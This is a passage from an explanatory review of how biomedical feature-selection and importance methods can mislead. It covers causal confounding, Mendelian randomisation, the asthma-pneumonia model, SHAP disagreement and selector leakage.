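By then, clinical trials were using the signatures to choose patients' treatment. One lung cancer trial used a genomic predictor to assign patients to cisplatin or pemetrexed, each combined with a second drug. The sensitive and resistant labels for pemetrexed were reversed, so if the method had worked, it would have recommended the drug for the patients least likely to benefit. Such an artefact can't be called useful even at a single site, because it could harm patients there.

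Duke ended the trials in 2010, and in 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity concluded that some of the published work contained false data. Someone outside the team could have checked the work most directly by rerunning the complete code on the raw data, with named labels instead of zeros and ones. Baggerly and Coombes cite a survey of 18 gene-expression papers from *Nature Genetics*, which required authors to deposit their data. The results of ten could not be reproduced even in principle.

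The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, responded in 2012 with a report on tests built from molecular data. It recommended that researchers make their data and code available, finalize every computational step of a test, and confirm the test on independent samples before using it to guide treatment in a trial. These steps would expose selection leakage and many labelling errors, but not an artefact also present in the independent samples.

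## Whether a selected feature is a cause

A feature can be free of artefacts, be selected in every resample and outperform random panels without helping to cause the disease. The disease may have changed the feature, or something else may have changed both. Better prediction does not help distinguish these cases from causation.

### Causes and effects in the same Markov boundary

A feature A causes a disease D if setting A to a different level, and letting everything else respond, would change the probability or severity of D. In Judea Pearl's notation, P(D | do(A = a)) is the probability of disease if someone sets A to the level a. A predictive model estimates only P(D | A = a), the probability of disease among people who happen to have that level.

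Suppose high blood sugar (A) damages the kidneys (D). Damaged kidneys clear less creatinine, a waste product, so its level in the blood (C) rises. Muscle produces creatinine, so muscle mass (S) raises it too. The causal diagram is

A → D → C ← S

The Markov boundary of D, a smallest set of features that makes all others uninformative about D, is {A, C, S}. Of these three, only blood sugar would change the kidney damage if a doctor altered it.

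Some numbers show how far the weights in a model can be from causal effects. Let

D = A + U and C = D + S + E

where A, S and the unmeasured influences U and E are independent and each have a variance of 1. The best prediction of D is then 0.5A + 0.5C − 0.5S, which explains 75% of the variance in kidney damage. Creatinine has the same weight as blood sugar, but a filter that removed one unit of creatinine from the blood would lower the predicted damage by 0.5 and leave the kidneys as they were. Muscle mass looks protective, although it has no effect on the kidneys. Even the weight of the true cause is wrong as a measure of its effect. Raising blood sugar by one unit raises the damage by a full unit, but its weight is only 0.5 because creatinine carries the rest of the information.

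A researcher who did not know the diagram could recover some of it from the data. Muscle mass and kidney damage are unrelated in the whole population but related among people with the same creatinine level. This pattern fits only if both raise creatinine, so the researcher could conclude that creatinine is an effect. The researcher could not tell whether blood sugar causes kidney damage or kidney damage raises blood sugar, because the same features would be independent under the same conditions either way. The direction of this arrow matters most for treatment. Measuring a second cause of kidney damage, unrelated to blood sugar, would settle it, because the two would be correlated if kidney damage raised blood sugar.

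### What a causal reading assumes

Even this partial reading depends on assumptions, and molecular data strain all of them.

The usual methods assume that no unmeasured factor influences two of the variables. If such a factor raises both a gene's activity and the risk of disease, the gene can belong to the Markov boundary without being a cause or an effect of the disease. These factors are common in tissue samples. A tumour sample contains immune cells, blood vessels and connective tissue in varying proportions, which can affect both the measured expression of thousands of genes and the patient's outlook. In breast cancer, the speed of cell division can also affect both. An array that measures RNA also leaves most protein activity unmeasured.

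The way a study recruits people can also create a link. Suppose half of a population carries a harmful gene variant, half smokes, the two are unrelated, and anyone with either gets the disease. Among the patients, half of the carriers smoke, but all of the non-carriers do, since they would not otherwise be ill. If smoking makes the disease progress faster, the variant will appear to slow it down. *Genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomization for informing disease therapeutics* (Paternoster, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) describes this problem, known as collider bias, and reports simulations of a variant that affected the onset of a disease but not its progression. A 95% confidence interval for the variant's effect on progression should include zero in 95% of simulations. It included zero in 90% when an unmeasured factor had a weak influence on both onset and progression, and in only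 35% when that influence was strongest. Every prognostic signature comes from a study of patients only, so the same bias could affect its genes.

Faithfulness, the condition that the causal diagram accounts for every independence in the data, fails when effects cancel. Suppose a gene directly raises the severity of a disease by one unit but also switches on a second gene that lowers it by one unit. The first gene is then uncorrelated with severity, so correlation gives a selection method no basis for connecting them. Exact cancellation may be rare, but cells have many mechanisms that counteract disturbances, and a near cancellation is enough to hide the effect in a study of ordinary size. Copied genes also break the condition, as do feedback loops, which most of these methods exclude from the start.

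A study must also have enough data to test whether two features are independent given others. Ten genes that are each high or low divide patients into 1,024 groups, so in a study of 78 patients most groups would be empty. Methods for continuous data avoid this by assuming that the relationships have a simple form, such as a straight line. Wan and colleagues found that these methods can still miss much of the true boundary.

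### C-reactive protein and heart disease

Using genetic data avoids some of these assumptions. Parents pass on one of their two copies of each gene at random, so inheriting a variant that raises the level of a protein is a little like being assigned to a higher level in a trial that starts at conception. Mendelian randomisation uses such variants to estimate the protein's effect on disease. If carriers of a variant have 0.2 units more of the protein and score 0.1 higher on a measure of disease, the estimated effect is 0.1 divided by 0.2, or 0.5 per unit of protein. Disease that starts in middle age cannot change the variants a person was born with, which rules out ordinary reverse causation.

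Paternoster and colleagues list three assumptions:

- The variant is associated with the protein.
- The variant is unrelated to anything that confounds the link between the protein and the disease.
- The variant affects the disease only through the protein.

C-reactive protein is a well-studied case. The liver releases it during inflammation, and people with more of it in their blood have more coronary heart disease. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives two explanations in which the protein does not cause the disease. Another factor may raise both the protein level and the risk, or undiagnosed early heart disease may raise the protein level. *The Association of C-Reactive Protein and CRP Genotype with Coronary Heart Disease* (2008), which drew on 18,637 people in five studies, 4,610 of them with the disease, adds that errors in measuring the protein could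 hide part of a real effect. The observed association could therefore overstate or understate the protein's effect on risk.

Genetic evidence suggests that C-reactive protein does not cause heart disease. *Incorporating biological and clinical insights into variant choice for Mendelian randomisation* reports that variants in *CRP*, the gene that encodes the protein, change its level but show no association with heart disease. Variants in another gene, *IL6R*, break the third assumption. *IL6R* encodes the receptor for interleukin-6, a signalling molecule that prompts the liver to make C-reactive protein. The variants act on the receptor first, and the receptor can affect the heart by other routes. So although the *IL6R* variants associated with more C-reactive protein are also associated with less heart disease, this does not show that the protein is protective. The likely cause is the receptor's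 signalling, with C-reactive protein as one of its by-products.

C-reactive protein can help a doctor estimate a patient's risk, but a drug that lowers it would probably not reduce that risk unless the drug acted on interleukin-6 signalling.

### Whether expression changes come before or after the disease

The same approach can test for effects in either direction. To test whether a gene's expression affects a trait, researchers use variants that act on the gene. To test the reverse, they use variants that act on the trait, such as those that raise body mass index (BMI), and check whether these also change the gene's expression.

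Porcu, Sadler and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially expressed genes reflect disease-induced rather than disease-causing changes in the transcriptome*, did both for 12 traits. These included BMI, height, blood fats, rheumatoid arthritis and schizophrenia. They took the effects of variants on expression from 31,684 blood samples and tested 19,942 genes. For each gene, their estimate of the trait's effect on its expression is

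α = Σⱼ βⱼγⱼ / Σⱼ βⱼ²

where βⱼ is the effect of variant j on the trait and γⱼ is its effect on the gene's expression. This is the slope of the line through zero that best predicts the γ values from the β values. If BMI lowers a gene's expression, variants that raise BMI a lot should lower the expression a lot, and variants that raise it slightly should lower it slightly.

A variant that misses this line by a wide margin probably acts on the gene by some other route. Of 52 associations that were significant at first, 16 contained such variants. Porcu and colleagues removed the outlying variants and repeated the tests, which left 51 associations involving 46 genes. The check also removed a suspicious link between a genetic tendency towards more education and the gene *STX1B*. A simpler method, which adds up a person's variants into one score, had found this link, but Porcu and colleagues traced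 it to a variant with strong effects on blood and body size.

Only one of the 46 genes also had a significant effect on the trait that influenced it. That gene, *FDFT1*, encodes an enzyme for making cholesterol. Triglycerides (a type of blood fat) raise its expression, which in turn lowers triglycerides.

#### Dividing up a correlation

Comparing patients with healthy people shows only correlations, so Porcu and colleagues next asked where these correlations come from. They measured the correlations between genes and nine traits in three European groups of 488, 609 and 991 people. BMI tended to have larger effects on the genes that were more strongly correlated with it. The correlation between these effects and the gene-BMI correlations was 0.11, or 0.37 after allowing for noise in both. For triglycerides, the corresponding values were 0.13 and 0.32. The effects of genes on traits had almost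 no relationship to the measured correlations, with values between 0.00 and 0.03 across the nine traits.

They then divided each gene's correlation with a trait into three parts: the gene's effect on the trait, the trait's effect on the gene, and confounding. For genes with a correlation stronger than 0.1, the average shares were:

| Trait | Gene affects trait | Trait affects gene | Confounding |
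|---|---|---|---|
| BMI | 0% | 17% | 83% |
| Triglycerides | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| HDL cholesterol | 0% | 6% | 94% |

On these averages, a correlation of 0.20 between a gene and BMI would consist of about 0.03 from the effect of BMI on the gene and 0.17 from confounding. The paper's title is therefore only half right, because causal effects run mostly from trait to gene but most of the correlation comes from confounding. Porcu and colleagues suggest that age and sex explain part of the confounding, although they had already adjusted the correlations for both. The mix of cell types in the blood seems a more likely source, since it varies between people and affects the expression of many genes.

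The share for confounding is what remains after subtracting the two causal estimates, so it includes any part of a causal effect that Mendelian randomisation misses. The method probably does miss some. The analysis found no significant effect of *ABCA1* on HDL cholesterol, yet people who inherit two faulty copies of this gene have Tangier disease, in which HDL almost disappears from the blood. Most of the data came from blood, but a gene may have its harmful effect in the liver or the brain. A few genes could also be true causes even if the average over many genes is 0%, and Porcu and colleagues expect most single genes to have tiny effects that add up.

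The nine traits in this comparison were measurements such as height, blood sugar and cholesterol, plus years of education, and none was a disease. The result plausibly extends to studies that compare patients with healthy people, because an illness can disrupt the whole body and affect many genes at once, but this comparison did not test that.

An experiment in mice gave some support. Researchers had switched mice from many inbred strains to a high-fat diet and recorded the changes in triglycerides and in gene expression in the liver. The genes that Porcu and colleagues had identified as affected by triglycerides were over-represented among those whose expression changed along with triglycerides (p = 0.0004), but the genes identified as affecting triglycerides were not (p = 0.7). But the diet could have changed both triglycerides and gene expression directly, so this is weaker evidence than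 an experiment that altered triglycerides alone would provide.

The selected genes in a signature could still be causes, but these results make that less likely. On this evidence, a gene that differs between patients and controls is much more likely to reflect the disease, or something that influences both, than to drive the disease. Porcu and colleagues conclude that such genes may be useful markers, but that returning them to normal levels will not necessarily change the course of the disease.

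### Diseased and healthy brains

A disease that changes gene expression may also distort the genetic studies meant to find its causes. Many brain studies use tissue from people who died with a neurological disease, and adjust statistically for the diagnosis. Haglund, Zuber and colleagues (2025), in *Cell state-dependent allelic effects and contextual Mendelian randomization analysis*, tested whether this adjustment is enough. They analysed 2.3 million cell nuclei from 391 brains, including 183 from people without brain disease and the rest from people with a diagnosis such as Alzheimer's, Parkinson's or multiple sclerosis.

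They looked for variants that affect the expression of nearby genes in each of eight cell types, and found them for 13,939 genes. Depending on the cell type, between 16.7% and 40.8% of these effects differed between diseased and healthy brains. Adjusting for the diagnosis corrects for a difference in a gene's average expression, but not for a variant that raises expression in healthy cells and does nothing in diseased ones.

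The difference affects which genes appear to be involved in a disease. Haglund and colleagues found 501 cases where the same variant probably affects both a gene's expression and a brain trait. In 118 of these (23.6%), the variant's effect on expression depended on disease. Chance would produce about 25 at the threshold they used. One case linked the gene *TP53INP1* to Alzheimer's through oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres. The estimated probability of a shared variant was 0.91 in the full set of brains but 0.04 in the healthy ones, and the signal came largely from the Parkinson's samples.

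Using only healthy brains more than halves the sample. The resulting loss of statistical power may explain part of the fall from 0.91 to 0.04, but it cannot explain why the smaller set also yielded 91 shared variants that the larger one had missed. Mendelian randomisation in the healthy brains identified 140 possible causal links between genes and traits. Haglund and colleagues replicated 11 of these in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and the other 129 are best treated as candidates.

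Mendelian randomisation also has the selection problem described earlier. Paternoster and colleagues found 28 studies that used Mendelian randomisation to look for causes of disease progression, and only one of them acknowledged that studying patients alone could bias the result.

### The pneumonia model that rated asthma protective

A feature can also predict an outcome because of how doctors respond to it. In the 1990s an American project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One method that produced readable rules predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

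Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* points out that their risk is lower only as long as doctors treat them quickly and aggressively.

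Suppose the risk of death is 12% for most patients, but for those with asthma it is 20% at home and 6% in intensive care. Suppose also that hospitals have always treated patients with asthma in intensive care. A model trained on past patients will then correctly predict a 6% risk for those with asthma. If a hospital uses this prediction to send them home, their risk rises to 20% and the prediction is no longer accurate.

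A logistic regression learned the same pattern, so the problem was not specific to one type of model. Neural networks were more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, and had presumably learned it too. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway because they could see the weight for asthma and change it. They rejected the networks mainly because they feared there were similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received more intensive care.

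Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible but still readable model to 14,199 of these patients, using 46 features. Its AUROC was 0.857, the best of the methods they compared. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and they suspected the same explanation. They could repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand, but such repairs work only when a doctor recognises a result as absurd. Most people would question a protective effect of asthma, but few could tell whether the weight for an obscure gene had the wrong direction.

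### Looking for relationships that do not change

Several methods try to select causes directly from observational data. One group relies on invariance, which means that a relationship is a better candidate for a causal one if it stays the same across hospitals, countries or laboratories (called environments). If blood sugar damages kidneys, its effect should be about the same in Vienna and Tokyo. The link between kidney damage and creatinine may differ, for instance because laboratories in the two cities measure creatinine differently.

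*StableMate* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method based on this idea. The method first searches for sets of features that predict the outcome when all the environments are pooled. Within each set, it then searches for the features whose relationship with the outcome stays the same across environments. It repeats both searches, typically 2,000 times, each time starting from about 100 features chosen by a lasso fitted to a random half of the samples. A feature passes if the searches select it clearly more often than a dummy feature that has no effect on any model. The paper calls these features "stable", meaning that their relationship with the outcome is constant across environments, not that resamples return the same list.

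In a simulation with 900 samples from three environments, the method gave its highest scores to a true cause of the outcome. An effect of the outcome predicted it well but had the lowest score for constancy. The lines relating this effect to the outcome had the same slope in every environment but different intercepts, as they would if each laboratory added a different constant to its readings.

Deng and colleagues applied the method to real stool samples from eight studies of colon cancer in seven countries. (The study sizes they list add up to 1,200 samples, but they give the total as 1,429.) Of 313 species of microbe, the method selected 23 as constant predictors. Samples differed more by study than by disease across all 313 species, but more by disease across the selected 23. This is partly because the method chose those species for their link with disease in the same samples. A separate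 analysis of the Austrian study found that *Prevotella copri* predicted cancer there but did not have the same relationship with it elsewhere.

A signature drawn from eight studies is more likely to work in a ninth, and filtering out features like *P. copri* is useful. The evidence that the 23 species cause cancer is much weaker. A tumour may bleed into the gut, narrow it or change what a patient can eat, and these changes could favour the same microbes in every country. Deng and colleagues state that constancy is not sufficient for causation. They add that a causal relationship must be constant "in some sense", but even a true cause may look inconsistent if diet or screening affects the cancer differently in each country.

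### A causal score that measures prediction error

Other methods use the vocabulary of causal inference without estimating the effect of an intervention. Lan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Mining Stable Disease Biomarkers*, start with a database of known interactions between genes. A neural network uses each gene's neighbours in this database, up to three steps away, to estimate the gene's expected expression. For each gene, they then fit a logistic regression that predicts disease from the gene's expression and from how far that expression departs from the network's estimate. They rank the genes by a quantity they call the average causal effect:

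(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is 1 if person i has the disease and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of disease. The genes with the lowest values come first.

Lan's measure is an average squared prediction error. An average causal effect usually means the difference in disease risk between setting a gene's expression high and setting it low, so a gene with no effect would score zero. On Lan's measure, zero is the best possible score, and a gene that predicted the disease perfectly would get it, even if the disease had switched the gene on. In a study with equal numbers of patients and controls, a gene unrelated to the disease would score about 0.25.

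The samples make it even harder to interpret the selected features as causes. The data for lung cancer, breast cancer and glioblastoma came from platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. A brain tumour such as glioblastoma could plausibly change the RNA in platelets, but it is much harder to see how that RNA could cause the tumour.

The method predicts well. Lan and colleagues compared it with five others on four diseases, using four types of classifier, and it had the highest F1 score in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The F1 score combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are right. They also divided the lung cancer data into five separate groups of people and selected 50 genes in each. Two lists shared 23.2 genes on average, slightly fewer than the best competitor's 25.7, but nine genes appeared in all five lists, compared with one for that competitor.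 These are good results for a diagnostic marker. However, the paper reports no experiment that changed a gene, so it provides no support for the claim that the method separates "genuine causal relationships from spurious associations".

### Editing the feature

The most direct test is to change the feature and see what happens. Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, describe a method for finding features of DNA sequences, with one example where an experiment of this kind bears on the result. The method fits several types of readable model, such as the lasso and small decision trees, to features that include the letter at a given position, the frequency of short motifs, and short programs written by a language model. It reduces each model to ten features and checks them at three levels, called tiers:

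1. It repeats the selection on 100 half-samples, in complementary pairs, and records how often each feature returns.
2. It measures how well each feature predicts the outcome on its own in held-out data, and compares the result with 100,000 shuffles of the labels.
3. It removes each feature from the ten-feature model, refits the model and tests whether its predictions on the held-out data get worse.

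A copied gene would fail tier 3 because the copy can replace it, so the method also removes groups of similar features together. Two genes that work only in combination would fail tier 2, as would a suppressor. The tiers cover three of the properties a selected feature can have, more thoroughly than most studies do. None of them tests for causation, and creatinine in the kidney example would pass all three.

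DNA sequence has an advantage over gene expression here. Reverse causation is unlikely because a cell's use of a gene does not normally change the gene's sequence. However, a variant may still be selected only because it is correlated with a nearby variant that is the actual cause.

RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, pauses at particular places along a gene. Saveliev and colleagues compared 249,836 pause sites in human cells with an equal number of other sites in the same genes, using the 101 letters of DNA around each site. The ten-feature models distinguished the two groups with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.96. The selected features included a G at the pause site, a C or T just after it, and the number of Gs in the ten letters before it.

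The researchers support the role of G with a genome-editing experiment, which several of them also describe in a companion paper. They inserted a stretch of 377 letters with no G near the start of a gene called *NDRG1*, and pausing almost disappeared within that stretch. They then turned the stretch around so that the enzyme read the opposite strand. Because C pairs with G, every C became a G, and pausing returned. This is a well-designed control because the inserted DNA had the same length and position both times.

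The experiment shows that the sequence of the inserted DNA affects pausing and strongly suggests that G matters. It does not isolate the selected features, because the inserted stretch removed both the Gs before the pause site and the G at the site itself, which earlier studies had already linked to pausing. Saveliev and colleagues conclude that the upstream Gs are essential, but confirming this would require changing those Gs alone. The experiment also covers only one gene.

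Support for another of their examples comes from older work. The method found that DNA regions rich in the letter pair CG are the first to regain a chemical mark that silences genes. This feature passed all three tiers and had an AUROC of 0.84 by itself. Other researchers had previously inserted DNA rich in G and C into cells and found that this was enough to start the silencing.

Saveliev and colleagues say that proving causation is outside the scope of their method. They present the method as a source of hypotheses and warn that a reproducible feature may be a proxy for something unmeasured. Their claim is more modest than the one Lan and colleagues make, and they have better causal evidence for it.

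Experiments on patients' gene expression are harder to interpret. A laboratory can switch off a gene such as *HK2* in cultured glioma cells and measure how fast they grow, but cultured cells have no immune system or blood supply. A change in growth would show that the gene affects those cells, which is necessary for developing a drug but often not sufficient.

### When a consequence predicts better than a cause

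There is a good argument that the developer of a diagnostic test need not care whether a selected feature is a cause. The test has to detect a disease, and an effect of the disease is often a better marker than a cause. Many people with a risk factor never develop the disease, while a direct effect is absent until the disease begins. In the kidney example, blood sugar alone explains 50% of the variance in kidney damage, while creatinine and muscle mass together explain 67%, although neither causes the damage.

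SeqMaestro gives a real example in which more accurate features reveal less about a mechanism. Saveliev and colleagues tried to distinguish stretches of DNA that are accessible in the embryonic brain from those accessible in the limbs. Ten features of the DNA sequence gave an AUROC of 0.742 and pointed to families of proteins that may control brain development. They then used ten outputs of AlphaGenome, a deep-learning model that predicts where proteins bind to DNA, and the AUROC rose to 0.888. Those outputs mostly concerned proteins active in many tissues, including RNA polymerase II, whose presence is a sign that DNA is in use. AlphaGenome also used a much longer stretch of DNA, which probably accounts for some of the increase in AUROC.

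The argument holds as long as people use the test only to learn a patient's current state. It fails when acting on a prediction changes the treatment that made the prediction accurate, as with asthma, or when a company develops a drug to target a marker.

Even a proven cause of a disease may not be a useful target for treatment. Paternoster and colleagues point out that smoking causes lung cancer, but giving up smoking does little to treat a tumour that has already formed. The causes of a disease's onset can differ from the causes of its progression, and a prognostic signature such as the 70 genes concerns progression. Most genetic studies concern onset. In a large catalogue of genetic associations that Paternoster and colleagues examined in 2017, only about 8% involved progression or severity, so there was little genetic evidence for or against most prognostic genes being causes of progression.

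## What a short list leaves out of the model and of the disease

A list can contain only true causes and still be far from complete. It is complete for the model if it accounts for everything the model uses to make predictions, and complete for the disease if it accounts for everything that affects who becomes ill and how badly. Researchers can check completeness for the model directly, because they have the model. Completeness for the disease depends on biology, and for most common diseases a list of ten genes leaves out much of what matters.

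### Three pipelines that each report ten genes

Suppose three teams each publish a list of ten genes. The first team fits a lasso that gives nonzero weights to ten genes. Anyone who has the weights can calculate a patient's prediction by hand. The weights fully describe how the model works, because in a plain linear model each gene has a straight-line effect and the genes do not interact. The gene names alone are less informative, since they do not show which genes raise the prediction and which lower it.

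The second team selects ten genes and then trains a black box on them, a model too complicated for a person to follow, such as a random forest or a neural network. No other gene can affect a new patient's prediction, so the list of inputs is complete. But the list doesn't show how the genes affect the prediction. For example, the predicted risk may rise only when two genes are both high, or it may be lowest at a moderate level of one gene and higher on either side.

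The third team trains a neural network on 15,000 genes, scores each gene's importance to the model and publishes the top ten. The other 14,990 genes can still affect the predictions.

| Pipeline | What the list accounts for | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model with ten features | Every prediction, if the weights are published too | How the team arrived at these ten |
| Selection, then a black box | All the inputs | Interactions, shapes of effect, the selection |
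| Large model, top ten scores | The highest scores from one scoring method | Most inputs, interactions, shapes of effect, the choice of model and method |

Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling*, measured how much a list from the third pipeline can omit. They trained several models on 14,373 genes to tell breast tumours from healthy breast tissue. They then masked genes in each model by replacing their values with reference values, starting with the least important genes. To keep its predictions intact, a logistic regression with a lasso penalty needed about 70 unmasked genes, a simple neural network about 1,400, and a logistic regression with a ridge penalty about 3,600. A top-ten list would name fewer than 1% of the genes that the neural network needed.

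The selection step is hidden in all three pipelines, and it can determine which genes a reader sees. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2025) fitted 10,000 ridge-penalised models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue across many cancers, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the patients. Average accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between the strongest and weakest penalties, but the models ranked different genes highest. *HMGCS2* was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits under the strongest penalty and in none under the weakest, while *CCK* was among them in 2 splits under the strongest and 87 under the weakest.

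Many researchers average the importance scores from a range of penalties and report the top 50 genes. Such a panel does not fully describe any one model. In Bensmail's simulation, the panel typically shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest single model. The closest model depended on where the researcher had centred the range, which few readers would think to ask about. For 43 of 50 simulated researchers, the panel also mixed genes from the two extremes more fully than any model they had fitted.

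### Sufficient and necessary features

A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if those features alone reproduce it, and necessary if removing them changes the prediction. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) applies both tests to models built on clinical data and calls the second "incomprehensiveness".

When features are correlated, a list can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose 20 genes all track one disease process with a variance of 1, each with an independent error of variance 0.25. A model predicts severity by averaging all 20 genes, and a paper lists ten of them. The average of the ten listed genes has a correlation of 0.994 with the model's prediction, so the list is sufficient for nearly every purpose. But the average of the ten unlisted genes has the same correlation, so the listed genes are not necessary.

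This calculation refits the model to the smaller set of genes. Without refitting, the answer reverses. Suppose a patient's 20 genes all have a value of 2, where the average patient has 0. The model predicts 2. If we set the ten unlisted genes to 0, the model still divides by 20 and predicts 1, so the list is no longer sufficient. Setting the ten listed genes to 0 instead also halves the prediction, so they now look necessary. A claim that a list is sufficient or necessary therefore means little unless the study reports whether it refitted the model.

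Bontonou and colleagues tried both versions on the breast data. With retraining, most models reached their full accuracy with only the ten top-ranked genes. They also reached it with only the 100 lowest-ranked genes, and randomly chosen genes fell between the two. Without retraining, the simple neural network kept its predictions even when all its important genes were masked, but masking a small share of the ridge model's important genes disrupted its predictions.

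About 90% of the genes differed significantly between the tumours and the healthy tissue, which explains why so many gene sets worked. Some of these differences may be technical, because the dataset combines tumours from one project with healthy tissue from another. A neural network did better when retrained on genes chosen by a standard statistical test than when retrained on the genes its own importance scores ranked highest.

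### How SHAP divides the credit

Many papers that rank features in a large model use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It divides the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction among the features. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) reports that this is the only additive division with certain desirable properties.

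To calculate a SHAP value, imagine revealing the patient's features to the model one at a time, in a random order, and noting how much the prediction changes when feature i arrives. The SHAP value φᵢ is the average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the average prediction when the model has only the features in S. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

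The model cannot run with missing values, so SHAP software has to fill them in, usually with values from other patients, regardless of whether they fit the values already revealed. Suppose genes A and B always have the same value, which is 2 for this patient and 0 on average. One model predicts A, and another predicts (A + B)/2. Both models make the same prediction for every real patient, but SHAP assigns 2 to A and 0 to B in the first model, and 1 to each in the second.

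A version called conditional SHAP fills in only values that are plausible given those already revealed. Knowing B then reveals A, so each gene gets a value of 1 in both models, even though the first model never uses B. The conditional version therefore reflects how the features are related as well as the model's arithmetic, which is all the usual version describes. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between importance methods mainly to how they treat correlated features and how they handle interactions.

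Splitting credit can also push an important process down the ranking. In the model that averages 20 genes, each gene has a SHAP value of 0.1 for the patient whose prediction is 2. If the model also used an unrelated gene that contributed 0.15, that gene would rank first, although the 20 genes together contribute more than 13 times as much.

The list also leaves out interactions between features. In the exclusive-or example, two genes predict the disease only together. The model predicts 1 for a patient with the disease and its average prediction is 0.5, so SHAP gives each gene 0.25, as if the two contributed separately.

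### How far importance methods disagree

An exact SHAP calculation with d features needs 2^(d−1) sets of the other features for each feature, so most software samples the sets, and two runs can give different answers. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on several datasets, including one on diabetes with 392 people and eight features. For one type of neural network, the top three features differed by more than the researchers' reference level in 30% of comparisons between runs. The leading feature kept first place in about 96% of the runs, so most of the change was lower in the ranking, around the point where a short list would end.

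Methods differ more in gene data. In *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, Zuo, Yang and Zhao (2026) compared six importance methods on 6,248 samples from 15 cancer types. For each cancer, they trained a neural network 50 times to predict survival from 2,000 genes and compared the top 100 genes from each run. Permutation importance, which shuffles one gene at a time and measures the loss of accuracy, had a median stability of about 0.02 after correction for chance, so its lists were almost as inconsistent as random ones. When other genes supply the same information, shuffling one barely reduces accuracy, and small random differences then determine the ranking. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, was the most stable method overall, but even in lower-grade glioma, where it did well, its median stability was only slightly above 0.41.

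Zuo and colleagues suggest that stability can serve as a practical sign of biological validity, because the more stable methods also listed more genes that individually predict survival. But predicting survival is a weak test of validity. In lower-grade glioma, a median of 96 of DeepSHAP's top 100 genes individually predicted survival, while Shimoni found that 80% of random gene sets predict survival in the same disease.

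Ali (2026), in *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, reports outright conflict between measures of gene importance. Ali trained a graph attention network, which weights the connections between genes, on blood samples from 76 people with and without ADHD. Some researchers treat genes with high attention weights as biological findings, but here those genes tended to rank low on both SHAP and permutation importance. However, the model did no better than chance (p = 0.327). Permutation importance measures how much accuracy a model loses when a feature's values are shuffled, and this model had no real accuracy to lose, so the conflict is weaker evidence about models that work.

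Clinical datasets have fewer features, and the results there are mixed. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, Alalawi (2026) trained five types of model on data from 615 people, mostly healthy blood donors, to classify the stage of liver disease. SHAP ranked the features very similarly across the three tree-based models, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. It agreed less with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the black box's outputs for similar patients. Depending on the model and the stage, the two methods shared between one and four of their top five features. Since the data have only 12 features, two random lists of five would share about two.

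*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) likewise finds that variants of SHAP agree on the top ten features in heart-disease data, while LIME ranks them differently. But *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* reports that SHAP and LIME fully agree on the top three features, and calls them "indisputably the core predictors": the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age. Agreement between two methods on one model is good evidence that the model relies on those features. It does not show that another accurate model would rely on them, or that lower-ranked features matter little.

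### When the choice of features gives away the answer

Some methods produce a separate short list for each patient. A selector model takes all of the patient's features as input and picks a few, and a predictor model then makes the prediction from those few. If the predictor is accurate, the selected features appear to be sufficient for the prediction.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that when the selector and predictor train together, a prediction may not depend on the values of the selected features, even though it appears to. Suppose the selector passes on the potassium level for patients it classifies as ill and the sodium level for those it classifies as healthy. The predictor can ignore both values and use only which of the two it received. The selector has made the diagnosis from the full record and encoded it in its choice of feature.

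In a standard test on images of handwritten digits, a published method called L2X selected one pixel from each 784-pixel image, and its predictor identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. To check whether the pixels themselves held the information, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate predictor on random subsets of pixels, so that the choice of pixels revealed nothing about the digit. Given L2X's selections, this predictor was right only 11.4% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Retraining a predictor on the selected pixels would not have exposed the problem, because it too could have learned to infer the digit from which pixel was selected.

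The same thing happened with chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% with the independent one. Jethani and colleagues then built REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random subsets from the start. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays and put REAL-X first almost every time.

These selectors can also leave out a feature that determines which others matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is high, images of the heart may best predict survival, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can use troponin to decide which of the two to pass on without listing troponin. In simulations with a feature of this kind, L2X and another published method, INVASE, selected it in only 24%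 to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always selected it.

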